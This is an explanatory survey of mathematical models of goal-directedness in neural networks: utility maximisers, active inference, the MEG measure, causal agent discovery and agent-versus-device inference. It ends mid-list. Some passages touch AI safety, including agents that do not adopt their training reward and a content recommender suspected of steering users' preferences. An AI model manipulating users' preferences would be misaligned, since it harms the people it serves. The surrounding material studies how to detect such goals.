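# Mathematical models of goal-directed behaviour and agency in neural networks

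## What do goals, agents and utility mean for a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions, called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step until the function's outputs score well on some numerical measure. That description includes no purposes, yet people explain what trained networks do by saying that they want things, and this is more than loose talk. Levine (2026) observes in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

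Research on goal-directedness, the extent to which the pursuit of some outcome explains behaviour, tries to define precisely what it means for a neural network to have goals. Much of its mathematics comes from economics, which models an agent as a maximiser of utility, and from theoretical neuroscience, which models an agent as a predictor that acts to make its predictions come true. Both models are older than today's networks, and applying them takes care because a trained network does not necessarily pursue the quantity that its training increases.

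### From scores to actions

A network that selects among options computes one score for each option, a *logit*. Its last step, the *softmax*, turns the scores s into probabilities:

P(option i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "left", "stay" and "right" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, since the common factor cancels. Each logit equals the logarithm of its option's probability plus a constant that is the same for every option.

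In a language model, the options are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of each next token in a large body of text. The logarithm turns the probability of a whole text, which is a product over tokens, into a sum. It also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The loss, or negative log-probability, is 0.69 when the model assigns the correct token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when it assigns 0.01.

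In reinforcement learning, the network acts and a program or a person scores the result with a number called the reward, without providing a correct answer to copy. Training raises the expected total reward. In the simplest methods, known as policy gradients, the training program samples behaviour from the network and compares its reward with the average. It then adjusts the parameters to make the sampled actions more probable if the reward was above average and less probable if it was below.

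Reward therefore works as a multiplier on a change to the parameters. The network need not receive it as an input, and there may be no reward at all once training ends. A utility function, by contrast, assigns numbers to outcomes, and an agent's choices maximise its expected value, or at least an observer can model them that way. Suppose a network steers a simulated mouse and earns reward for reaching cheese, which is in the right-hand corner on every training run. "Go to the cheese" and "go right" then earn exactly the same reward, and they lead to different behaviour only when somebody moves the cheese. Levine warns that agents trained on a reward function often fail to adopt it as their effective utility, especially when conditions after training differ from those during it. Nobody yet has a theory that predicts the effective utility from the training process, which Levine thinks would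 be an important advance.

### States, observations and policies

The mouse is a running example in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). In one version, it starts at the centre of a grid, with a block of cheese at the far left or the far right. It doesn't know its own position or the cheese's, but it can smell which direction the cheese is in. It smells, moves, smells again and moves again.

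The standard formal setting for such a problem is the *partially observable Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some *state* (here, where the mouse and the cheese are), which the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an *observation* that depends on the state (the smell) and takes an *action* (left or right). The world then moves to a new state. The process is called "Markov" because the new state depends only on the old state, the action and chance. A *policy*, π(a | h), is a rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action a given the history h of observations and actions so far. A language model can be described in the same way. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat the past tokens as the model's observations, its vocabulary as its set of actions and its softmax output as the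 policy.

An agent may also have a *world-model*, an account of how states produce observations and how actions change states. This model can be wrong. In Levine's example, a pizza drone has a harmless goal, but its map marks a highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. Given a world-model, an agent can hold a *belief*, a probability distribution over the hidden state, and update it by Bayes's rule as observations arrive. Suppose the mouse's nose points the right way four times in five, with independent errors. If the mouse starts at 50–50 between left and right, one sniff pointing left raises its belief in "left" to 0.8, and a second sniff pointing left, before it moves, raises it to 16/17, or about 0.94.

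### Entropy and divergence

Two quantities measure how spread out a distribution is and how far one distribution lies from another. Call −log p(z) the *surprise* of seeing z for someone who gave it probability p(z). *Entropy* is the average surprise of a distribution at its own samples:

H(p) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A mouse that heads towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2 has a policy entropy of 0.50 nats. A mouse that chooses each direction with probability 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options, and a mouse that always heads towards the cheese has an entropy of zero.

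The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is the extra surprise that comes from having the wrong distribution in mind:

KL(r‖s) = Σ r(z) log [ r(z) / s(z) ]

Here the samples come from r and the observer believes s. If the mouse chooses between two moves with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and the observer expects equal probabilities, the divergence is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats. If the mouse chooses with equal probabilities and the observer expects 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.22 nats, so the measure is not symmetric. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree.

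Pretraining lowers a language model's average surprisal on human text. This average equals the KL divergence from the distribution of human writing to the model's distribution, plus the entropy of human writing. The model cannot affect the entropy, so training can lower the average only by reducing the divergence.

### The utility maximiser

In the economists' model, an agent has a world-model and a utility function u, and it picks the policy with the highest expected utility, which is the average of u weighted by the probability of each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet 0, and being dry and unencumbered 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4, so the walker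 should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The best choice under uncertainty therefore depends on the spacing of the utilities as well as their order.

Why should an agent's preferences have such numbers behind them? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered in the 1940s with a theorem about preferences between *lotteries*, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. It assumes four axioms:

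- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. (This axiom is the most disputed where the agent is a group.)
- Transitivity: an agent that weakly prefers A to B and B to C also weakly prefers A to C.
- Continuity: small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse a preference, so if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
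- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.

If all four hold, there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when the expected value of u under L is at least as high as under M. The function is unique, except that we can multiply it by a positive number and add a constant.

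The proof constructs the utility function from the mouse's preferences. Suppose the mouse's best outcome is cheese, its worst is a cat, and an empty corner is somewhere in between. By continuity, there is a probability p at which the mouse is indifferent between the empty corner for certain and a gamble that yields cheese with probability p and the cat otherwise. The utility of the empty corner is p, with cheese at 1 and the cat at 0. By independence, the mouse is indifferent between any lottery and one in which each outcome is replaced by its equivalent cheese-or-cat gamble. Every lottery therefore reduces to a single overall probability of cheese, which is its expected utility, and the mouse prefers the lottery with the higher probability.

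The theorem shows that an agent satisfying the axioms behaves *as if* it maximised u. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, an agent whose preferences can be represented by a utility function need not have one, and the same preferences can also be represented as those of an agent that does not maximise expected utility. A network's parameters may therefore contain nothing that corresponds to u.

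The theorem also gives no reason to expect that a given network satisfies the axioms. Levine offers two reasons to expect that it does. First, an agent with cyclic preferences will pay to trade its way round the cycle and end up poorer than it began, so competition may weed out such agents. Second, reinforcement learning builds a numerical objective into training. The first reason applies only where something exploits the inconsistency. The second concerns the training objective, which may differ from the network's own, as the example of the mouse in the right-hand corner showed. Experiments are needed to determine how closely trained networks fit the model.

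Real agents also make mistakes, and the softmax is a convenient way to model an agent that maximises utility imperfectly. In a *Boltzmann policy*, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). The rationality parameter β ranges from zero, where the agent chooses at random, to infinity, where it always takes the best action. MacDermott and colleagues give the mouse a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. At β = log 2, the mouse goes the right way with probability 0.8.

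### The active predictor

The utility maximiser has to carry out exact Bayesian updates and search an exponentially large space of futures. *Active inference*, a model from neuroscience, starts with an agent that lacks the computing power to do either.

In perception, applying Bayes's rule exactly requires a difficult sum over every possible hidden state, so the agent considers only a family of simple beliefs q and picks the one with the lowest *variational free energy*. The free energy equals the KL divergence from q to the exact Bayesian answer, plus the agent's surprise at the observation. The surprise doesn't depend on q, so choosing q to lower the free energy brings q closer to the exact answer. The agent can calculate the free energy without the difficult sum over hidden states. If the family contains every distribution, the agent picks the exact Bayesian answer.

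Action needs a goal, and here the model makes its unusual move. The goal is a probability distribution g over observations, high on those the agent would like to receive. Levine illustrates this with body heat: if an animal's g is concentrated almost entirely at 37°C, then being chilled counts as a surprise, and the animal reduces that surprise by dressing warmly. The agent scores a policy π by its *expected free energy* and prefers a low score:

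G(π) = Σₜ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σₜ I(zₜ; xₜ)

The first term is the expected surprise of future observations xₜ, measured against the goal. The second, *mutual information*, is the expected KL divergence between the agent's beliefs about the hidden state zₜ after the observation and its beliefs before. It measures how much the agent expects to learn, and it is subtracted, so expecting to learn more lowers the score.

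The mouse has a single step in which it can sniff or sit still. Sitting still yields silence, which carries no information. Sniffing yields "left" or "right", which is correct four times in five. The mouse slightly prefers silence, with g equal to 0.36 for silence and 0.32 for each smell. On the goal term alone, sitting still wins because it has the lower score, 1.02 against 1.14. But a sniff will move the mouse's belief from 50–50 to 80–20 one way or the other, a gain of 0.19 nats, which is the divergence calculated above. Subtracting this gain lowers the score for sniffing to 0.95, so the mouse sniffs.

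*EcoNet* (2025), which applies active inference to household energy use, splits the same total into *risk* and *ambiguity*. Risk is the KL divergence from the predicted observations to g, and ambiguity is the average entropy of the observations once the state is known. For the sniff, risk is 0.45 and ambiguity is 0.50, which again add up to 0.95. When the agent is also unsure how its world works, the information term can cover the parameters of the world-model as well as the hidden state, as in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026).

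Proponents often present the information term as a consequence of a single principle, that agents minimise free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) examined that derivation in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* and found a gap. They extended the variational free energy to future observations in what they argue is the natural way, and the resulting quantity discourages exploration. It differs from the expected free energy by exactly the information gain. On their analysis, the modeller adds the information term; it does not follow from the principle. They propose another objective, built from the divergence between predicted and desired futures, that gives the term a clearer basis. The term is still useful. An agent that only tried to avoid surprise, judged by its own predictions, would seek out a dark, quiet room and stay there. This is an old objection to free energy minimisation,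 and the usual reply relies on both the goal distribution and the information term.

### Translating one model into the other

Both models can share a world-model. They differ in the following respects.

| | Utility maximiser | Active predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the goal | Utility u over whole trajectories | Distribution g over observations |
| Belief update | Exact Bayes's rule | Closest belief in a tractable family |
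| Choice of policy | Highest expected utility | Lowest expected free energy |
| Value of information | Only as a means to later outcomes | Also valued directly |

If the utility of a trajectory is defined as the sum of log g(xₜ) over its steps, the first term of the expected free energy is minus the expected utility, so an agent that minimised only that term would be an ordinary utility maximiser. Conversely, applying a softmax to any bounded utility on observations gives a goal distribution. For example, utilities of +1 for cheese and −1 for none give g values of 0.88 and 0.12, whose logarithms differ from the original utilities by the same constant. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) treats preferences as exponentiated rewards in this way. The correspondence covers only utilities that add up over time and depend only on observations. It therefore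 excludes the utility of a mouse that cares whether its distant nest is safe, whether or not it ever finds out.

Only the information term remains after the translation. A utility maximiser will sniff if the smell helps it find cheese later, but it will not give up any quiet for a fact it can never use. The active predictor in the example gave up some quiet without considering any later step. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) accordingly describes information gain as an intrinsic objective of the agent. Levine interprets it more modestly, as a one-step substitute that requires little computation and replaces the long-range planning that would reveal how the information is useful.

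Lee, Kondor and Ngo apply the translation to neural networks. Because pretraining maximises log-probability, they take log P, the logarithm of the network's own output distribution, as its implicit utility, so the outputs it predicts with higher probability have higher utility. This modelling choice is questionable because a prediction need not express a preference. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.9 does not necessarily hope for rain. The choice is more natural for a language model generating text, since its predictions about the next token are also its actions.

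### What survives a change of description

A *structural invariant* is a quantity or relation that stays the same under a stated change. For example, softmax probabilities stay the same when every logit shifts by the same amount. Replacing a utility function u with au + b, where a is positive, changes neither a utility maximiser's choices nor the ratio between two differences in utility. In the first umbrella table, utility rises as much from wet to dry-but-encumbered as from dry-but-encumbered to dry-and-unencumbered. In the second, the upper increase is twice the lower one. This difference in ratio is a real difference between the two walkers, but a utility of 10 has no meaning by itself. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove a different kind of invariance for a network modelled as several combined components. The overall distribution stays the same when one component is replaced by several that jointly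 reproduce it and share its weight.

Invariants separate facts about an agent from arbitrary choices of notation. They also show that the scale of the utilities is part of the active predictor's goals but not the utility maximiser's. Doubling the utilities in the cheese example leaves the utility maximiser's behaviour unchanged, but it sharpens the active predictor's goal distribution from 0.88/0.12 to 0.98/0.02, which gives wanting cheese more weight relative to wanting information.

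### When may one speak of goals at all?

Neither model includes a criterion for when applying it is justified. Daniel Dennett proposed one that has shaped much of the later mathematics. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing will do what it is designed to do, which is how people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively this way is a believer in the fullest sense.

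An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it then predicts behaviour is a matter of fact. Dennett makes this point in reply to the objection that such goals exist only in the observer's mind. He imagines Martians who can calculate the motion of every particle on Wall Street, and so foresee each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they fail to see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order with the same effect, they have missed a real pattern. There is a further reason to take the intentional stance towards neural networks. Engineers write the training procedure, but the parameters come out of training, so there is seldom a blueprint from which to take the design stance.

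A second objection, more troublesome for a mathematical theory, is that a goal can be made up to fit any behaviour. Dennett concedes that a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He rules it out because this description adds no predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would stay put, and we chose the desire to match. The same can be done for any network whose policy gives every action a nonzero probability. If we define the utility of each action as the logarithm of its probability, the policy is a perfect Boltzmann maximiser with β = 1. This is as true of a chess champion as of a network with random parameters. A goal therefore helps explain a system only if it is simpler than the behaviour it accounts for, or if it was fixed beforehand and still predicts what the system does.

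## How can an observer tell whether a system is pursuing a goal?

An observer who names a goal in advance can measure how well it predicts what a system does. MacDermott and colleagues propose one measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which scores how much better than chance a hypothesised goal predicts a policy.

### Scoring a hypothesised goal

The observer begins with a causal model, a set of variables joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. The simplest version of the mouse example has three variables: S is the side the cheese is on, D is the mouse's move, and T is whether the mouse gets the cheese. In this version the mouse can see the cheese, so an arrow runs from S to D. S and D each also have an arrow to T. The observer picks D as the candidate decision and T as the candidate target, then supposes that the mouse has a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and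 −1 for missing it.

A clumsy mouse may still want cheese, so supposing that a mouse wants cheese should not mean predicting that it will always find it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every expected utility that some policy could achieve, which for the mouse means every number from −1 to 1. For each level they take the policy with the highest entropy, since it assumes nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does. For example, a mouse could achieve 0.6 by heading for the cheese with probability 0.8 on either side. It could also do so by always succeeding when the cheese is on the left and succeeding with probability 0.6 when it is on the right. The first policy has an entropy of 0.50 nats and the second averages 0.34 across the two sides, so the first represents that level. This fits the supposition, because wanting cheese gives no reason to expect a bias to the left. For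 a single decision, these highest-entropy policies are the Boltzmann policies, with one value of β for each level of expected utility.

The observer then finds which of them best predicts the mouse's actual moves, and subtracts the score of a random guess:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π Σ [ log π′(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/n) ]

Here π is the actual policy, π′ ranges over the highest-entropy policies, n is the number of options, and the sum runs over the decisions. If the mouse heads for the cheese with probability 0.8, the best predictor has β = log 2 and assigns the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50. A random guess gives −0.69, so MEG is 0.19 nats. If the mouse always heads for the cheese, the best predictor has infinite β and predicts every move correctly, so MEG is 0.69 nats.

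| Chance of heading for the cheese | Expected utility | Best-fitting β | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |

The score measures the evidence for cheese-seeking over random movement. Each run of the 0.8 mouse adds 0.19 nats on average, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 16 runs, compared with five for the perfect mouse. MEG is never negative and never exceeds the sum of log n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options at each one. Long tasks therefore allow much higher scores. For example, a hundred moves with four options each could yield up to 139 nats.

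Multiplying the utility by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves MEG unchanged. Doubling the utility, for example, only halves the best-fitting β. MEG adapts *maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, a method for inferring a reward function from behaviour. Applying the older method directly to a known utility gives a result that depends on the utility's scale. With the cheese utility, its formula gives the perfect mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.13. Doubling the utility raises this to −0.018, which makes the mouse look more goal-directed even though only the units have changed.

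The multiplier may be negative, so a mouse that always flees the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither result is likely to be an accident. To give the fleeing mouse a negative score instead, one can multiply MEG by the sign of the policy's expected utility minus that of random choice. MEG is zero if an agent's actions cannot affect the target, as with a mouse and tomorrow's weather, because every policy then has the same expected utility and the highest-entropy one is random choice.

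At the best-fitting β, the model policy and the actual policy have the same expected utility. For a given task and utility function, the MEG score depends on the actual policy only through its expected utility, so the lopsided mouse also scores 0.19. With a known utility, MEG is therefore a rescaled measure of performance, and a low score may mean that the mouse does not care about cheese or that it cannot find any.

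### Longer tasks and unknown goals

When an agent makes many decisions in sequence, an algorithm called *soft value iteration* finds the highest-entropy policies. It applies to Markov decision processes in which the agent sees the state. The calculation starts at the last step, where the value Q of an action is just its expected utility, and works backwards:

Qₜ(d) = E [ Uₜ + (1/β) log Σ exp(β Qₜ₊₁(d′)) ]

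The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a softened maximum. This soft maximum is close to the value of the best next action when β is large, but a small β also makes it higher for states that offer several decent actions. The model policy at each step is a softmax of βQ. To fit β, the observer raises it if the actual policy achieves higher utility than the model policy and lowers it if the utility is lower. The predictive score is a concave function of β, so any local maximum this search finds is also the global maximum.

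An observer often doesn't know what a system's goal might be. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender suspected of trying to change users' preferences in some unknown direction. In such cases, the observer can specify a class of utility functions and take the highest MEG that any of them achieves. For the mouse and the cheese, invariance leaves only three cases to consider: more utility for cheese, more utility for no cheese, and indifference. For larger problems, a neural network can represent the utility function, and gradient ascent adjusts its parameters together with β. This search can stop at a local maximum, so it yields a lower bound on MEG.

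If the class of utility functions is too broad, even Dennett's lectern counts as goal-directed. For example, if utility can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer choose target variables that exclude the actions. They note that scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little, because that text consists of the model's own actions.

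An observer can find evidence of a distant goal without looking at the distant future. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a target T only through some intermediate variables S, the agent's MEG with respect to S is at least as high as its MEG with respect to T. The proof turns a utility function over T into one over S by assigning to each value of S the expected utility of T given that value. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so every highest-entropy policy for T is also one for S. An agent that is goal-directed towards next week's state of the world must therefore look goal-directed towards tomorrow's, if it can affect next week's state only through tomorrow's.

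### What the scores look like in practice

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner. Its reward is +10 in the top right corner, −10 on the cliff squares between the two corners, and −1 everywhere else. With probability 0.3, wind moves the agent one square further up than its action would.

One experiment measured maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in an environment with a cliff, using policies that usually choose the best action but choose at random a fraction ε of the time. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.9, MEG with respect to the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.008, and MEG with an unknown utility fell from 26.1 to 0.09. At ε = 0.1, a utility function fitted to the policy scored about ten times higher as a predictor of its behaviour than the reward it was mostly maximising. This is probably because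 MEG assumes a soft-optimal agent, which seldom makes mistakes that greatly reduce its reward. When these policies chose at random, they stepped towards the cliff as readily as away from it, which lowered their expected reward and hence their MEG with respect to that reward.

In the other experiment, the policies were optimal and the task became easier as the goal grew from one square to four. MEG with respect to the true reward was 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. The overall fall makes sense because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of pursuing the goal, although the score rose slightly at the last step. With an unknown utility, the score stayed between 32 and 35. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it well. For the one-square goal, the unknown-utility estimate of 34.3 was lower than the known-utility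 score, which shows that the search did not always find the best utility function.

These experiments were small and used a complete simulator. The algorithms require an observer to run other policies in the same environment, so recorded behaviour is not enough, and the computation may be intractable for large problems. The scores also apply only to the situations in which the observer measured behaviour. Two policies that differ only in their first move may visit different parts of the grid and get very different scores. The mouse trained with cheese in the right-hand corner would score equally well for "reach the cheese" and "go right" if it were tested only with the cheese in that corner.

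### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. This definition also removes the need to nominate a decision variable. A firm is an agent in this sense because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

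A mouse stands on ice between two squares. It goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The model's ordinary variables are the mouse's choice D, its position X and its utility U. For each of these, the model also has a *mechanism* variable, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism of U is the probability that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule.

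1. Hold every variable fixed except two, vary one of the pair, and draw an arrow to the other if it responds. Repeat for all pairs. If the cheese moves mostly to the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, its decision rule changes, so an arrow runs from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. An arrow also runs from the mechanism of X to that of D, since a mouse on ice that usually reversed its steps would do better to choose the opposite direction.
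2. Check which arrows reflect things the system values for their own sake. Cut the link from position to cheese, so that where the mouse stands no longer affects whether it eats. The mouse stops responding to the ice, which shows that it cared about position only as a means. Its response to a change in U survives the corresponding test, because nothing in the model lies downstream of U. It disappears only if the mouse's choice no longer has any effects. Kenton and colleagues call such an arrow *terminal*.
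3. Label a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities joined by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, this procedure recovers the correct diagram of agents, decisions and utilities. One demanding assumption is that every agent responds optimally, in every decision, to every change the experimenter makes. The experimenter must also be able to impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its causes, and the agents must be able to learn of it. The theorem therefore applies to ideal experiments and agents, and the procedure is easier to use as a thought experiment than in a laboratory.

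Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Most policies produced by reinforcement learning are fixed once training ends. If somebody reverses the controls, the frozen network carries on as before, so it is generally not an agent by this definition. The training process does count as an agent, because training with reversed controls would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat in the same way. It does not adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known this would happen. A language model could pass the test without retraining, since it may change its behaviour after reading in its prompt that the controls are reversed.

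The same reasoning exposed a possible flaw in a safety proposal for content recommenders. The proposal was to reward the recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually fit such a model to past data. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the data would change, which would change the predicted clicks and, in turn, the trained policy. On that reading, the recommender adapts to how it influences people, so its influence is goal-directed.

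The *actor–critic* architecture, a common design in reinforcement learning, shows that one system may contain several agents. One component, the actor, chooses an action A, and another, the critic, estimates the reward for each possible action. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward R. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as maximising Q(A), the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic as minimising the squared error of that estimate, (R − Q(A))². The procedure identifies both components as agents. The critic's rule responds directly to changes in how the world works, but the actor's rule does not respond to them if the critic's rule stays fixed, because the actor's objective depends only on the critic's estimate.

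The actor's goal is a high reward estimate from the critic, and the critic's goal is an accurate estimate. Together they raise the reward, though neither has that as its goal. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent would wrongly suggest that the system has no incentive to influence the world. If the modeller leaves out the internal variables, the procedure finds a single agent that seeks reward, and Kenton and colleagues consider that coarser description accurate too. The number of agents therefore depends on the model's level of detail, and a system can have a goal that none of its components has.

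MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same mouse model with or without mechanism labels, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only when the labels are there. The procedure also gives only a yes-or-no answer, while MEG measures how goal-directed a system is. Unlike MEG, however, the procedure considers how a system would behave under interventions that change its circumstances. MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying MEG to behaviour under such interventions to distinguish true goals from goals that merely fit behaviour under the usual conditions.

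### Agent or device?

MEG compares a goal with random choice. A sceptic may reply that beating random choice is easy, and that the proper rival is a mechanical explanation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set up that contest. They describe a *device* by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs and an *agent* by the goal it pursues, with some rate of error. The observer starts with a probability of one half on each kind of description, spreads it over many particular devices and many particular goals, and applies Bayes's rule to what the system does:

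P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [ P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device) ]

Orseau and colleagues steered a triangle round a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, then compared two kinds of explanation for its path. One treated the triangle as an agent with four possible goals, one for each balloon. The other treated it as a device whose moves each depended on its last move and on what lay directly ahead, which allows about 10¹⁴ different deterministic rules. The better explanation is the one that makes the path more probable.

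| Behaviour | Surprise if a device (nats) | Surprise if an agent (nats) | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
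| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

One short rule accounts for the wall-follower better than any of the four goals does, although "it wants to avoid walls" would also describe its behaviour. The agent that took almost twice as many steps as it needed still counted as an agent, because a purely reactive rule would seldom reach such an awkward spot. The path with a change of target counted as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues had allowed agents to switch goals occasionally. Without that assumption, the surprise under the agent description rose to 92.1 and the device description fit better. For the random path, "device" is hardly an explanation, because guessing each of the 100 moves at random gives a surprise of 138.6 nats, which is lower than under either description.

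Complexity also explains why people readily apply the intentional stance to some reactive systems. Orseau and colleagues cite the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which plays well even without searching ahead. Describing the network mechanically takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. They consider a thermostat a borderline case because the mechanical description, "start heating below the set temperature", is about as simple as the goal-based one, "keep the temperature near the setting".

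Kenton and colleagues point out that when a system makes only one binary choice, any description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to compress. They also note that an observer who considers only what a system actually does may mistake luck for purpose, as with the rock in the pipe. Experiments that change the environment deal with both cases, because even a simple policy may adapt to the change, while the rock will not.

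An observer can also examine a system's internal state. According to MacDermott and colleagues, Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo base a definition of agency on whether that state can be interpreted as a set of beliefs about the hidden state of a partially observable Markov decision process. They apply the definition to Moore machines, whose output at each moment depends only on their internal state. For example, a mouse might have a counter in its head that goes up by one when it smells cheese to the left and down by one when it smells cheese to the right. If smells are correct four times in five, an observer can interpret a count of 1 as a belief of 0.8 that the cheese is to the left, and a count of 2 as a belief of 16/17. This interpretation is consistent because each new smell changes the counter to match the belief that Bayes's rule would give.

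An interpreter can also read the counter in more than one way. If smells were correct nine times in ten, a count of 1 would correspond to a belief of 0.9 and a count of 2 to 81/82, and the counter would still follow Bayes's rule perfectly. We can infer from the internal state that the mouse is accumulating evidence about the cheese, but not how reliable it takes its nose to be.

### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

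Behaviour doesn't uniquely determine a system's goal either. Suppose the mouse on the ice chooses to go right. It may want the cheese and believe, correctly, that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. It then expects to get the cheese with probability 0.70 if it goes right and 0.30 if it goes left. Or it may hate cheese and believe that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1. It then expects to avoid the cheese with probability 0.70 if it goes right and 0.30 if it goes left. Both mice assign the same value to each action, so they will behave identically, including making the same mistakes, as long as they keep those beliefs.

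The system's competence is a third unknown. A mouse that reliably reaches the cheese could like cheese and be good at getting it, or it could dislike cheese and consistently choose the actions that serve it worst, which corresponds to a large negative β. Preferring the simpler hypothesis hardly helps, because the two descriptions differ only in the signs of β and of the mouse's preference for cheese.

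An experimenter can distinguish a mouse that loves cheese from one that hates cheese but has false beliefs about where it is by showing both mice the cheese's location. For each such experiment, the experimenter must assume something about what the mouse learns from it. An observer who already knows an agent's utility function can infer its world-model from its behaviour across enough situations. With MEG, the observer must instead know how the environment works, and uses the true environment to work out what an agent with a given goal would do. MEG can therefore give misleading scores for an agent with a false world-model. Levine's pizza drone, which has a faulty map, would score low for the goal of delivering pizzas to customers and high for the goal of leaving pizzas in traffic.

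An older and more general ambiguity arises because a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. MEG handles this case by adding the principle of maximum entropy, which does not come from the behaviour itself. If the mouse is indifferent between all outcomes, the highest-entropy policy is random choice and the score is zero.

### Does agency depend on the observer's frame?

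In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) treat the need for added principles as a general feature of agency. They start from an account in which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that checking each condition requires a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

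- The boundary: an observer could treat a person's stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. For a learning algorithm that uses a neural network, the agent might include the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. The optimal policy can differ depending on where one draws the line.
- The source of action: whether a causal analysis finds an agent depends on which variables it includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method.
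- The goal: a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°" perfectly. As with Dennett's lectern, the observer needs some principle to dismiss that goal as empty.
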